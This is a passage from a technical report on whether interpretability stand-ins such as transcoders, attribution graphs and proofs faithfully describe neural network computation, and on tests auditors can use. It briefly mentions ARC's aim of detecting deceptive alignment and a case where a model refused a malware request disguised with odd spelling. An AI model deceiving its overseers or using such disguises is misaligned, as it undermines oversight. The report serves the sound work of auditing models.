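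Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models that predicted the next character of Java code. They reduced the dimensions of one attention head at a time and tested the models on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The largest effect came from a head that helps copy words from earlier in the program. With that head simplified, the model kept 75 percent of its correct predictions for repeated words in Java, but as few as 61 percent in the unfamiliar languages. They found no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, so a simplification can also work as well on new inputs as on familiar ones.

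They suggest two causes. The simplifications came from familiar data, so they could miss directions that matter only on unfamiliar data. They could also miss directions that vary little but are still important. Including unusual inputs would help with the first problem, if the auditor knew which ones to include, but not necessarily with the second.

### Replacing a layer with a transcoder

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders to trace circuits through feed-forward layers. A transcoder is a simplified version of a layer, learned through training. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but its activations are computed from the layer's input and its sum estimates the layer's output. It therefore serves as a hypothesis about how the layer turns one vector into another, as well as a description of what a vector contains,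 which is all a sparse autoencoder provides. That hypothesis can be wrong even if every feature is readable and every estimate is accurate.

Predicting a layer's output from its input seems to help a transcoder find the right units. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer could be active at once. Because they knew the true units, they could check what each method recovered from one layer. The transcoder's normalized error was 0.01, against 0.038 for a sparse autoencoder. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and the closest vector in the dictionary was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. But a cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so even with an error of 1 percent, the transcoder could be badly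 wrong about the units. Both methods also had the advantage of being given the correct dictionary size and number of active entries.

### A feature for one memorized input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, constructed a case in which a transcoder invents a mechanism. The layer he studied takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, which two simple neurons per number can do:

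|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. When Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs to this layer, it learned almost exactly these neurons. He then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5 percent of the training data. The transcoder now learned an additional feature:

p · ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

This feature activates on p and outputs p. The layer itself processes p like any other input, so an auditor who read the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the layer had memorized p.

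Olah says this error occurs only if the input recurs in the transcoder's training data and training penalizes active features. The extra feature can handle p alone, which would otherwise take three active features, one for each nonzero number. How much the transcoder memorized depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the penalty. Common boilerplate meets the first condition in ordinary text, although the toy model can't show how often real transcoders make this mistake. A feature of this kind is correct if the layer itself has memorized the text.

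### Comparing slopes as well as outputs

The error shows when p changes slightly. With λ = 1 and b = 2, the memorization feature outputs (1, 1, 1) for the first three numbers, as the layer does. But if x₁ falls to 0.9, the layer outputs (0.9, 1, 1), while the feature outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

A Jacobian is a table of such local slopes, showing how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At p, the first three rows and columns are:

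| | Layer: x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Memorization feature: x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on y₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect on y₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect on y₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Olah added a penalty equal to the sum of the squared differences between the two Jacobians, which is 6 in this example. Computing full Jacobians for a large layer would take a lot of compute, but comparing their effects on random directions estimates the same penalty. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorization feature, though it left the features for the three numbers slightly distorted.

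Olah presents this as a preliminary remedy with two weaknesses. First, a transcoder can improve its slopes by using features that have large weights but are barely active, which some sparsity penalties hardly penalize. Second, a perfect match may be undesirable, because if the real layer stores features in superposition, its slopes include interference that a good explanation should leave out.

In real models, transcoders often seem to compute differently from the layers they replace, judging by their Jacobians, which measure how outputs change with small changes in input. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, reports that in an 18-layer Anthropic model, the transcoders' Jacobians seemed to match the layers' less closely as the transcoders got larger. The paper also describes transcoder features that work like a lookup table for addition, with one for "6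 + 9 ends in 5". Other research suggests that models represent numbers geometrically and add them through simple transformations, a structure the lookup table misses even though its answers are correct. The paper's alternative stand-in, whose units each apply a linear transformation instead of adding a fixed vector, matched the layers' Jacobians better.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of a transcoder and a layer in Gemma 3 4B, compared with 0.58 for the two small tables above. Almost all the match came from features that nearly copy single neurons, and the other features alone reached only about 0.05. A low score is partly unavoidable because a transcoder with few active features can respond to only a few independent directions. But this limit doesn't explain why the features that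 nearly copy neurons match so much better than the rest.

### Attribution graphs

When each layer has its own transcoder, a trace can become long because similar features appear in layer after layer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) shortened these traces with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. The average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long, compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders.

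Replacing all the feed-forward layers with the transcoder's estimates produces a replacement model. The best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had selected prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence, so easy tokens didn't inflate the score. Barez and colleagues still cited this figure in November 2026.

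Ameisen and colleagues make the replacement model exact for a given prompt by fixing the attention patterns and LayerNorm scales at the original model's values and adding back the transcoder's error at each layer. The outputs then match by construction, so the match is not evidence that the mechanism is right. They use this corrected model to draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are tokens, active features, errors and possible outputs. The strength of a link is the source's activation times a fixed weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming link strengths.

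Such a graph is a hypothesis about the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses a graph in which a "Texas" feature leads to the answer "Austin" for a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers replaced that feature with one for California, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld consider this a better test than matching outputs because the new answer comes from the original model, although the features still belong to the transcoder.

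Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, including researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and Goodfire, have replicated and extended Anthropic's method.

### How a stand-in can skip a step

The freedom to write to later layers can also hide steps that the model performs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, demonstrates this with a two-layer network that its researchers built by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true if a differs from b and c differs from d. Each input is 1 or −1. The first layer compares the pairs:

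e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1 and b = −1, then e = 1 and f = 0. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The other pair works the same way, so i is 1 when the two values in each pair differ, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly but never activated a second-layer feature. Four of its first-layer features each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the final answer directly. Four others handled inputs with an equal pair. The circuit runs straight from the inputs to the answer, as if the second layer didn't depend on the first. But when the connection between the layers is cut in the network itself, the network can no longer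 compute the answer. Transcoders trained for single layers recovered both steps.

The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. In Ameisen and colleagues' method, an active feature costs

λ · tanh(s · ‖w‖ · z)

where z is its activation, s is a constant, and w is one long vector made by joining everything the feature writes to the different layers. Suppose each layer needs an output vector of length 1 and all activations are 1. Ignoring tanh and the constants, two features that each write to one layer cost 1 + 1 = 2. One feature that writes to both costs √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. For N layers, the comparison is N against √N. The same arithmetic causes feature absorption in sparse autoencoders. With a TopK limit, which counts only active features, writing to another layer costs nothing extra.

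A shortcut may need many more dictionary features, since it has to detect combinations of inputs that the model handles in steps. The penalty depends on how many features are active at once, so a large dictionary of rarely active features can still score well. But the toy network has only 16 inputs, and the researchers say lookup tables may be infeasible in more realistic settings.

### Indirect evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma 2

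If cross-layer transcoders take shortcuts in real models, early features should account for a disproportionate share of the computation. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder and a set of single-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, using otherwise similar methods. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the single-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers.

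In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the direct contributions to the top prediction came from the first two layers of a cross-layer transcoder, whereas with single-layer transcoders the contributions built up roughly evenly across layers. This comparison is weaker because it used existing transcoders from different developers, so other differences in training may partly explain the result.

The two methods also led to different explanations of how Gemma completes the MIT license, a standard text for free software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The single-layer transcoders revealed features that promote forms of "sell" and others that respond to lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features also activated on 11 of 20 other texts with such lists and on none of 20 control texts. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect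 on an invented license. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these features, and its graph suggested that the model had simply memorized the license.

The researchers call the evidence from real models indirect because nobody knows the true circuits. They acknowledge that Gemma may use a lookup table here and that the intermediate step may be an artifact of the single-layer transcoders. The intervention supports the verb features, but changing activations can also affect the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, as the work on patching showed.

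Shabalin and Piotrowski found another preliminary sign in two cross-layer transcoders. Features that wrote more to later layers tended to resemble single neurons less, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93.

One proposed remedy is to penalize each layer's output vector separately, so that features no longer get a reduced penalty for writing to several layers. A commenter who had tried this on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how active features were distributed across layers. The researchers also suggest letting features write only to the next few layers. That would rule out the longest shortcuts but could split up features that really persist through many layers.

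### Whether a skipped step matters if predictions hold

When the researchers posted the work online, one commenter asked them to find inputs on which the stand-in and the network disagreed, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. The commenter said unfaithful circuits matter only if they lead to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. One of the researchers replied that faithfulness requires more than matching outputs. For example, two systems could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and comparing their outputs would not reveal that their methods differ.

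A simple shortcut for the toy network shows how hard the difference can be to find from outputs. Replace the second step with the sum of four units, one for each true input, such as

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

for a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1. This sum equals i on all 16 inputs. It also equals i whenever all four inputs lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so testing fractions in that range would not expose it. The two do come apart farther out. For a = b = 1, c = 1.5 and d = −1.5, the network gives i = 1 and the shortcut gives 0.

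An intervention reveals the difference on an ordinary input. If an auditor sets e to 0 while the network processes (1, −1, 1, −1), i falls from 1 to 0. The shortcut doesn't use e, so it predicts no change.

An auditor who only wants to forecast outputs can reasonably judge a stand-in model by whether it matches the audited model's outputs on unfamiliar inputs, although nobody can test every such input. An auditor who wants to monitor or edit an intermediate step also needs evidence that the step exists in the audited model, because a correct forecast doesn't show that it does.

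### How far perturbations support the graphs

Ameisen and colleagues also acknowledge that even a transcoder with zero error on its training data might compute a different function than the model does and fail on unfamiliar inputs. They hope that varied training data and the requirement to match every layer reduce this risk, but they can't guarantee it. They give an example of a step that the cross-layer transcoder may skip. When a model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the single-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another across layers, but the cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction.

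The researchers therefore tested their graphs by changing features in the original model. The graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of ablating the first feature. The researchers also made matching changes in the original model and in the stand-in corrected for a particular prompt, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The errors grew considerably over more layers, especially in the size of the effects. A graph may therefore describe a single step fairly well but a long chain of steps poorly.

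The case studies use coarser tests. They usually change several related features at once, try different layers, and report the layer where the change had the greatest effect. These tests can confirm the general direction of an influence, but not the individual links in a graph.

Replacing only some of the layers can also reveal errors that a full replacement would hide if its later layers learned to compensate for earlier ones. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes sparse add-ons that make one model's layers imitate those of a related reasoning model. Without an extra training term, the internal activations matched closely, but the outputs diverged much more when the researchers mixed the imitated layers with the real ones.

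Attribution graphs take attention patterns as given, so some miss the important step even when their links are correct. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature marked the text after "(B)" as the correct option, but it didn't show how the model had recognized 1945 as the right year. In another case, a user disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes for the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal.

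## Small arithmetic networks: a clean account revised, then tested by proof

Researchers can run every possible input through a network that only adds small numbers, which they can't do with a language model. Such networks have become a standard test case for interpretability. An early account of one looked nearly complete, but researchers have since revised it more than once. They have also tried to turn accounts of similar networks into mathematical proofs.

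### Addition on a circle

Modular addition keeps only the remainder of a sum after division by some number P. A clock does this with P = 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do it with P = 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorized those pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it became almost perfect on the rest too. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

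Nanda and colleagues concluded that the trained network places each number on a circle and adds angles. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/P. The network represents the number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), then combines the two numbers using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Its last weights give each possible answer c the score

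cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder.

With P = 5 and k = 1, neighboring numbers are 72 degrees apart, so 3 and 4 have angles of 216 and 288 degrees. For 3 + 4, the first identity gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81, which is the cosine of 144 degrees, the angle of the number 2. The answer 2 then scores 1, the answers 1 and 3 score 0.31, and the answers 0 and 4 score −0.81.

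With P = 113 and only the frequency k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and the answers next to it would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. The network instead adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

### Evidence for the account

Periodic patterns in the weights and activations first suggested this account, which Nanda and colleagues then checked in several ways. The weights from neurons to logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Along each direction, the predicted function of a + b explained 93 to 98 percent of the variance in the neurons' activations. Two further tests showed that the ten directions were both sufficient and necessary. Keeping only the activations along them halved the model's loss, and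 removing those activations raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

Nanda and colleagues also used the account to find a change during training that the ordinary training and test losses did not show. They removed the five frequencies from the logits at different stages and measured the loss on the training pairs. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, this loss rose while the ordinary losses stayed flat. The network was coming to rely on the circular mechanism thousands of epochs before it could add unfamiliar pairs.

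However, these experiments established what the feed-forward layer produces, and left open how its neurons produce it.

### The same circles, another algorithm

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two one-layer transformers with P = 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which weights both numbers equally whatever they are. Both networks arranged the numbers on circles. But the method that Nanda and colleagues described, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock, has to multiply a function of a by a function of b, which ordinary attention can do and constant attention can't.

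The network with constant attention used what they call the pizza algorithm. It averages the two points on the circle and works with the midpoint. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the angle of the sum, and the score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the center. In the example with P = 5, the midpoint of 3 and 4 is at 252 degrees, and doubling this gives 504 degrees, the same as 144. The midpoint is 0.81 from the center, so the right answer scores 0.81. The numbers 0 and 2 have the same sum modulo 5, but their midpoint is closer to the center, so the right answer scores only 0.31. The clock algorithm would give the right answer a score of 1 in both cases. When two numbers are almost opposite each other on a circle, the pizza algorithm can hardly distinguish the answers, so the network needs other frequencies to cover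 those pairs.

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how a small change to each number's vector affects a logit. Averaging treats the two numbers alike, so the effects should match. Distance irrelevance is the standard deviation of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A value near 0 means the difference largely determines the logit, as the pizza formula predicts.

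| | Constant attention (pizza) | Ordinary attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

With the pizza network reduced to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the network's logits, while the clock formula still explained 75 percent. An auditor who knew only the clock formula might have accepted 75 percent as good enough, especially after seeing the circles.

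### Inside the feed-forward layer

Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that the feed-forward layer doubles the angle by running every input through it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how the neurons do this. They found that each neuron in a pizza network responds mainly to one frequency, with its own shift φ in angle, and that its output weights are shifted by almost exactly 2φ. Writing k for the frequency in radians, they showed that the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

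∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve. With eight evenly spaced shifts, the sum for the right answer might come to 0.79 or 0.60, depending on where the shifts fall, while the exact value is 0.67. The trained network has 512 neurons for four frequencies, and its average error was 3 to 5 percent.

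This explanation also let Yip and colleagues bound the error without running every input. The part of the curve they needed to bound has a slope of at most 2, so the widths and positions of the rectangles limit how wrong the sum can be. The resulting bounds were 48 to 70 percent, 11 to 16 times the actual errors. The bounds are loose because errors in neighboring rectangles partly cancel, and the researchers had no efficient way to account for this.

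They also found that the clock formula fit the complete logits of their pizza network better than the pizza formula did (R² of 0.98 against 0.86). The neurons carry a second, much smaller wave at twice their main frequency. Like the small weights in pruned networks, this wave has more effect than its size suggests. It raises the right answer's score for the pairs on which the pizza algorithm is weak, which makes the logits resemble the clock's. Zhong and colleagues had noticed extra circles at double frequency and concluded that they mattered little, because those circles alone gave 16.7 percent accuracy and the main circles alone gave 99.7 percent. But a component can leave accuracy almost unchanged and still affect how far the right answer's score exceeds the others.

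The explanation fits some networks better than others. Yip and colleagues trained 151 models, and in 100 of them every neuron had matching input and output frequencies. Among those 100, the numerical errors were below 10 percent for 82 percent of the combinations of model and frequency.

Later work questions whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe both as versions of one method, in which neurons at each frequency narrow down the possible answers and the network combines the results. They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with P. For P = 113, their formula implies that four random frequencies give at least an even chance that every wrong answer scores below the correct one by at least a tenth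 of the maximum score. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) likewise proposes that the networks compute the same geometric map through different intermediate steps.

This is partly a question of how much detail a description should include, but the distinction matters to anyone who alters a network. When Zhong and colleagues left only one circle, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for particular differences between the two numbers, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference.

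### Turning an explanation into a proof

Good fits and successful ablations had supported an incomplete account of these networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter test: using an explanation to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy. Running every input proves the exact accuracy without any understanding of the model, but takes the most computation. Proving that accuracy is at least zero takes no work but is useless. A good explanation should allow a proof that is much shorter than running every input and still gives a bound close to the true accuracy. The proof has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

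They tested this on a simpler task than modular addition: finding the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Their transformers had one attention head and no feed-forward layer. The head puts about 3.4 times as much attention on a number as on the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to. They trained 151 models from different random starts and applied 102 proof strategies to each, then tested the approach on 604 more models with other sequence lengths. The table shows averages for some of the strategies.

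| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million sequences | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers and assume the worst for each group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy works because of how attention averages its inputs. The model must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences built from the same numbers. Using this fact made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the accuracy it guaranteed by less than five percentage points.

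Among proofs of similar length, the bound tended to be tighter for models that fit the explanation more closely. For one type of proof, closeness of fit explained 41 percent of the variation in the bound. Tightness therefore seems to reflect faithfulness, though other things also affect it.

### How small errors add up

The explanation of attention was very accurate. In the matrix that determines attention, the pattern "attend more to larger numbers" was about 620 times as strong as the next one, and dropping everything else causes little error. But that matrix is a product of several others, and multiplying them takes time. When Gross and colleagues avoided this by simplifying each of those matrices separately, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

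Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small contributions to a logit, each either 0.1 or −0.1. If their signs are unrelated, they typically add up to about 1 in either direction, which is harmless if the right answer leads by 5. But a proof that doesn't check the signs has to cover the worst case, a total of 10, so it can't certify the answer. Checking the actual total for every input would solve the problem, but the proof was meant to avoid that work.

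Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, even a correct account of a network's main mechanism may not lead to a short proof.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, treat a tight bound on accuracy as strong evidence for an explanation and a useless bound as only weak evidence against it. They studied 100 small networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Earlier researchers had found two kinds of regularity in the neurons of such networks and built a different explanation on each. All 100 networks had both regularities, but a proof based on one explanation gave a lower bound of 0 percent accuracy for every network, and the other explanation left out too much of the computation to yield a useful bound.

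Their own explanation, which also covers how the neurons work together, let them prove that 45 of the networks were at least 95 percent accurate, in about a third of the time it took to run every input. For roughly half of the networks, it guaranteed nothing. When they examined these failures, they found that many of the networks differed from the explanation despite their tidy structure, for example by lacking some of the neurons it requires. The usual interventions were less informative. Even on a network that one of the earlier explanations could not fit, they gave results in the same direction as those reported as support for that explanation.

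### How far the proofs reach

Writing a proof by hand for each model and task would be impractical for large models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to build one from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to reconstruct activations in many layers. The proof moves through the model layer by layer:

error after a layer ≤ K · (error before it) + new error

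where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 3 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound after ten layers is about 295. In a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the method gave meaningful bounds within single feed-forward layers but none for the whole model.

Part of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron. Penalizing this overlap during training made the crosscoder easier to use in a proof. With the penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one middle layer preserved 63 percent of the reconstruction's benefit to the model's predictions, up from 10 percent without it. The paper still describes the method as impractical for large models.

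Other researchers prove narrower claims. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits in image models that provably agree with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs. *BlockCert* (2025) uses a theorem checked by the proof assistant Lean to combine error figures for the blocks of TinyLlama, a small language model. Because researchers measured those figures on sample text, the result doesn't cover all inputs.

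Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bound how far sparse autoencoders and transcoders can deviate from GPT-2's own computation when synonyms replace words in a sentence. Each bound applies to one layer and to the neighborhood of particular inputs, and the deviations grow in later layers. Retraining one autoencoder to reduce its bound lowered it by about 90 percent, but they could still guarantee a place in the top 20 for only two or three of its 20 most active features. They attribute this partly to GPT-2, which changed its predicted next token in 21 percent of cases when a synonym replaced a single word. They can't yet combine the results for separate layers into one for the whole model.

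A proof also needs an exact statement of what counts as correct. Addition has one, but nobody has written an equally exact definition of a harmful answer.

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, which would let small errors cancel. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, is pursuing this approach. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes algorithms that estimate a network's behavior from its weights without running it on samples. ARC hopes such estimates could one day reveal deceptive alignment in the most advanced models, but these results are for feed-forward networks with random weights. Trained networks are difficult even when tiny. ARC has closely studied three models from its *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters, and fully understands only the smallest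 of the three.

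## Which test would have exposed each failure

The eight cases went wrong for four main reasons. Some explanations rested on narrow data. Others left out part of the computation, called the residue. Sometimes a search found a mechanism that the model doesn't use, and sometimes the training objective rewarded tidiness more than faithfulness. Most cases had more than one of these causes, but the table lists only the main one.

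| Case | What looked clean | What it left out | What exposed the gap | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT neurons | A theme in the ten strongest sentences | Other themes in other kinds of text | The same neurons on four datasets | Narrow data |
| Softmax linear units | One meaning at strong activations | Features in weak activations, which LayerNorm enlarges | Examples from the whole range, before and after LayerNorm | Residue |
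| Sparse autoencoders | Readable entries and accurate reconstruction | Many true features, and exceptions to the labels | Partly random dictionaries and artificial data | Objective |
| Single directions | A patch that changes the answer | The pathway the model normally uses | Patching the whole activation vector | Search |
| Weight-sparse circuits | A few nodes that do the task | The rule the full model follows | A nonsense task, repeated searches and new prompts | Search |
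| Pruned networks | Weights that divide into modules | Decisions as complex as before, and small weights that mattered | Circuits for each class, and restored weights | Residue |
| Stand-in models | Short paths and matching outputs | Intermediate steps | Known networks, slopes and interventions | Objective |
| Arithmetic networks | Numbers on circles and a formula that fits | How the neurons do the calculation | A rival formula and attempted proofs | Residue |

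An auditor can't know in advance which cause will apply, and so needs a test for each.

### Narrow data

To find out whether an explanation holds beyond the data it came from, an auditor can do the following:

1. Gather inputs from several sources, including the kind the model will meet in use, and set one source aside.
2. Sample from each unit's whole range of activations, at the point where the next layer reads them.
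3. Write down the explanation and what it predicts for particular inputs from the source set aside. Choose inputs for which a rival explanation predicts something else.
4. Run the model and count the wrong predictions without changing the explanation.

Writing down the predictions before running the test matters because an auditor who has seen the results can usually adjust an explanation to fit them. Prompts with two names of the same gender would have been a good test of Drori's circuits, because the two candidate rules predict opposite pronouns on those prompts.

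Reading ten examples from each of ten activation bands in four sources means 400 texts per unit instead of ten. For a dictionary of 73,728 entries, that is about 29 million texts. Language models can do much of the reading, or the auditor can test only the units that a safety claim depends on.

Rare triggers can still go undetected. If one text in 100,000 activates a unit for an unexpected reason, a random sample of 10,000 texts has about a 90 percent chance of missing it. More data also can't replace interventions. Guo and colleagues prove that a model's activations and outputs on natural inputs generally don't determine what happens when someone changes an activation, because the change may go in a direction in which activations don't vary across those inputs.

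### Controls with nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had run many comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability needs similar controls, since many of its methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They propose this test:

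1. Choose a score for the explanation, such as the accuracy of a probe.
2. Make B control networks with the same architecture but without the mechanism, for example by randomizing the weights.
3. Apply the whole method to each control, including any search.
4. Compute p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1).

A small p means that networks without the mechanism rarely score as well as the real network. If none of 20 controls matches the real network's score, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

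When Méloux and colleagues trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using BERT's activations, every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than 100 randomized copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers significantly beat the randomized copies. The test measures what the trained layers add, so the other layers can still carry information about parts of speech, because word vectors already reveal much of it and even random layers pass it on.

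The choice of control affects the conclusion. In an experiment on place locations, Méloux and colleagues kept the trained word vectors of Pythia-160M and randomized only the layers after them. The word vectors alone explained about 45 percent of the variance in latitude and longitude. The trained model's last layers still did significantly better than the randomized ones, so the later layers added something in this case.

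Some controls, such as randomly rotating a layer's activations, take no more than one run of the model. Others require repeating a compute-intensive method, and few auditors would have the resources to train 20 more sparse autoencoders.

For methods that search for a circuit, a nonsense task is often a better control than random weights because it keeps all the working parts that the search could misuse. The auditor invents a rule that the model can't have learned, runs the same search, and compares the resulting circuit's size with that of the supposedly real one. Drori's nonsense circuit was larger, but nobody has established how large the difference should be.

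### Repeating the search

An auditor can also repeat a search on the real network with different random seeds, then compare what the circuits it finds predict on new inputs. Comparing their connections is less informative, since circuits with different connections can do the same thing. Each additional run takes more compute, and a few runs may not be enough. If 90 percent of runs find one rule and 10 percent find another, five runs have a 41 percent chance of finding both, and 20 runs have an 88 percent chance.

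Circuits can also disagree because the network has more than one way to do the task. Méloux and colleagues describe a network in which two units, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Three circuits match its outputs perfectly: A alone, B alone, and both together. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A alone and B alone. If an auditor sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1 but the circuit with only B predicts 0, which rules that circuit out. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Without these interventions, the auditor should report all three circuits. In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate the candidates.

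Even well-known circuits may contain unnecessary parts. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues developed statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behavior, whether the behavior is confined to the circuit, and whether every part of the circuit is necessary. In two of the six circuits they tested from earlier research, they could remove 20 percent of the connections with little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

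### Objectives that reward tidiness

If a method's training objective favors the wrong explanation, retraining will usually repeat the error. A better check is to apply the method to a network whose mechanism the auditor already knows, because someone built it by hand or generated its activations from chosen features. The auditor lists where the method missed known parts and where it reported parts that don't exist, then varies the sparsity penalty to see which errors change. Such tests exposed feature absorption in sparse autoencoders and skipped steps in cross-layer transcoders. The networks are small, so the tests take little compute but can't guarantee that a method that passes will work on a language model.

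On a real model, the auditor has to score an explanation on something its training objective didn't reward. Interventions work for this if they test the explanation's individual steps as well as the final output.

### Causal scrubbing, step by step

*Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., 2022), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes a systematic way to do this. The auditor writes the explanation as a diagram of what each part of the model computes and what it depends on. The test then makes many swaps in the same run, all of which should be harmless if the diagram is right, and measures how much performance the model loses.

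Suppose a model takes three numbers and should answer "yes" if the first or the second is above 3. According to the explanation, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the two results. Part C and the third number are irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), the right answer is "yes", and the test goes as follows:

1. Start from the output. D should give "yes", so pick a random input for which D should also give "yes", such as (8, 0, 4). On this input, A should give "yes" and B "no".
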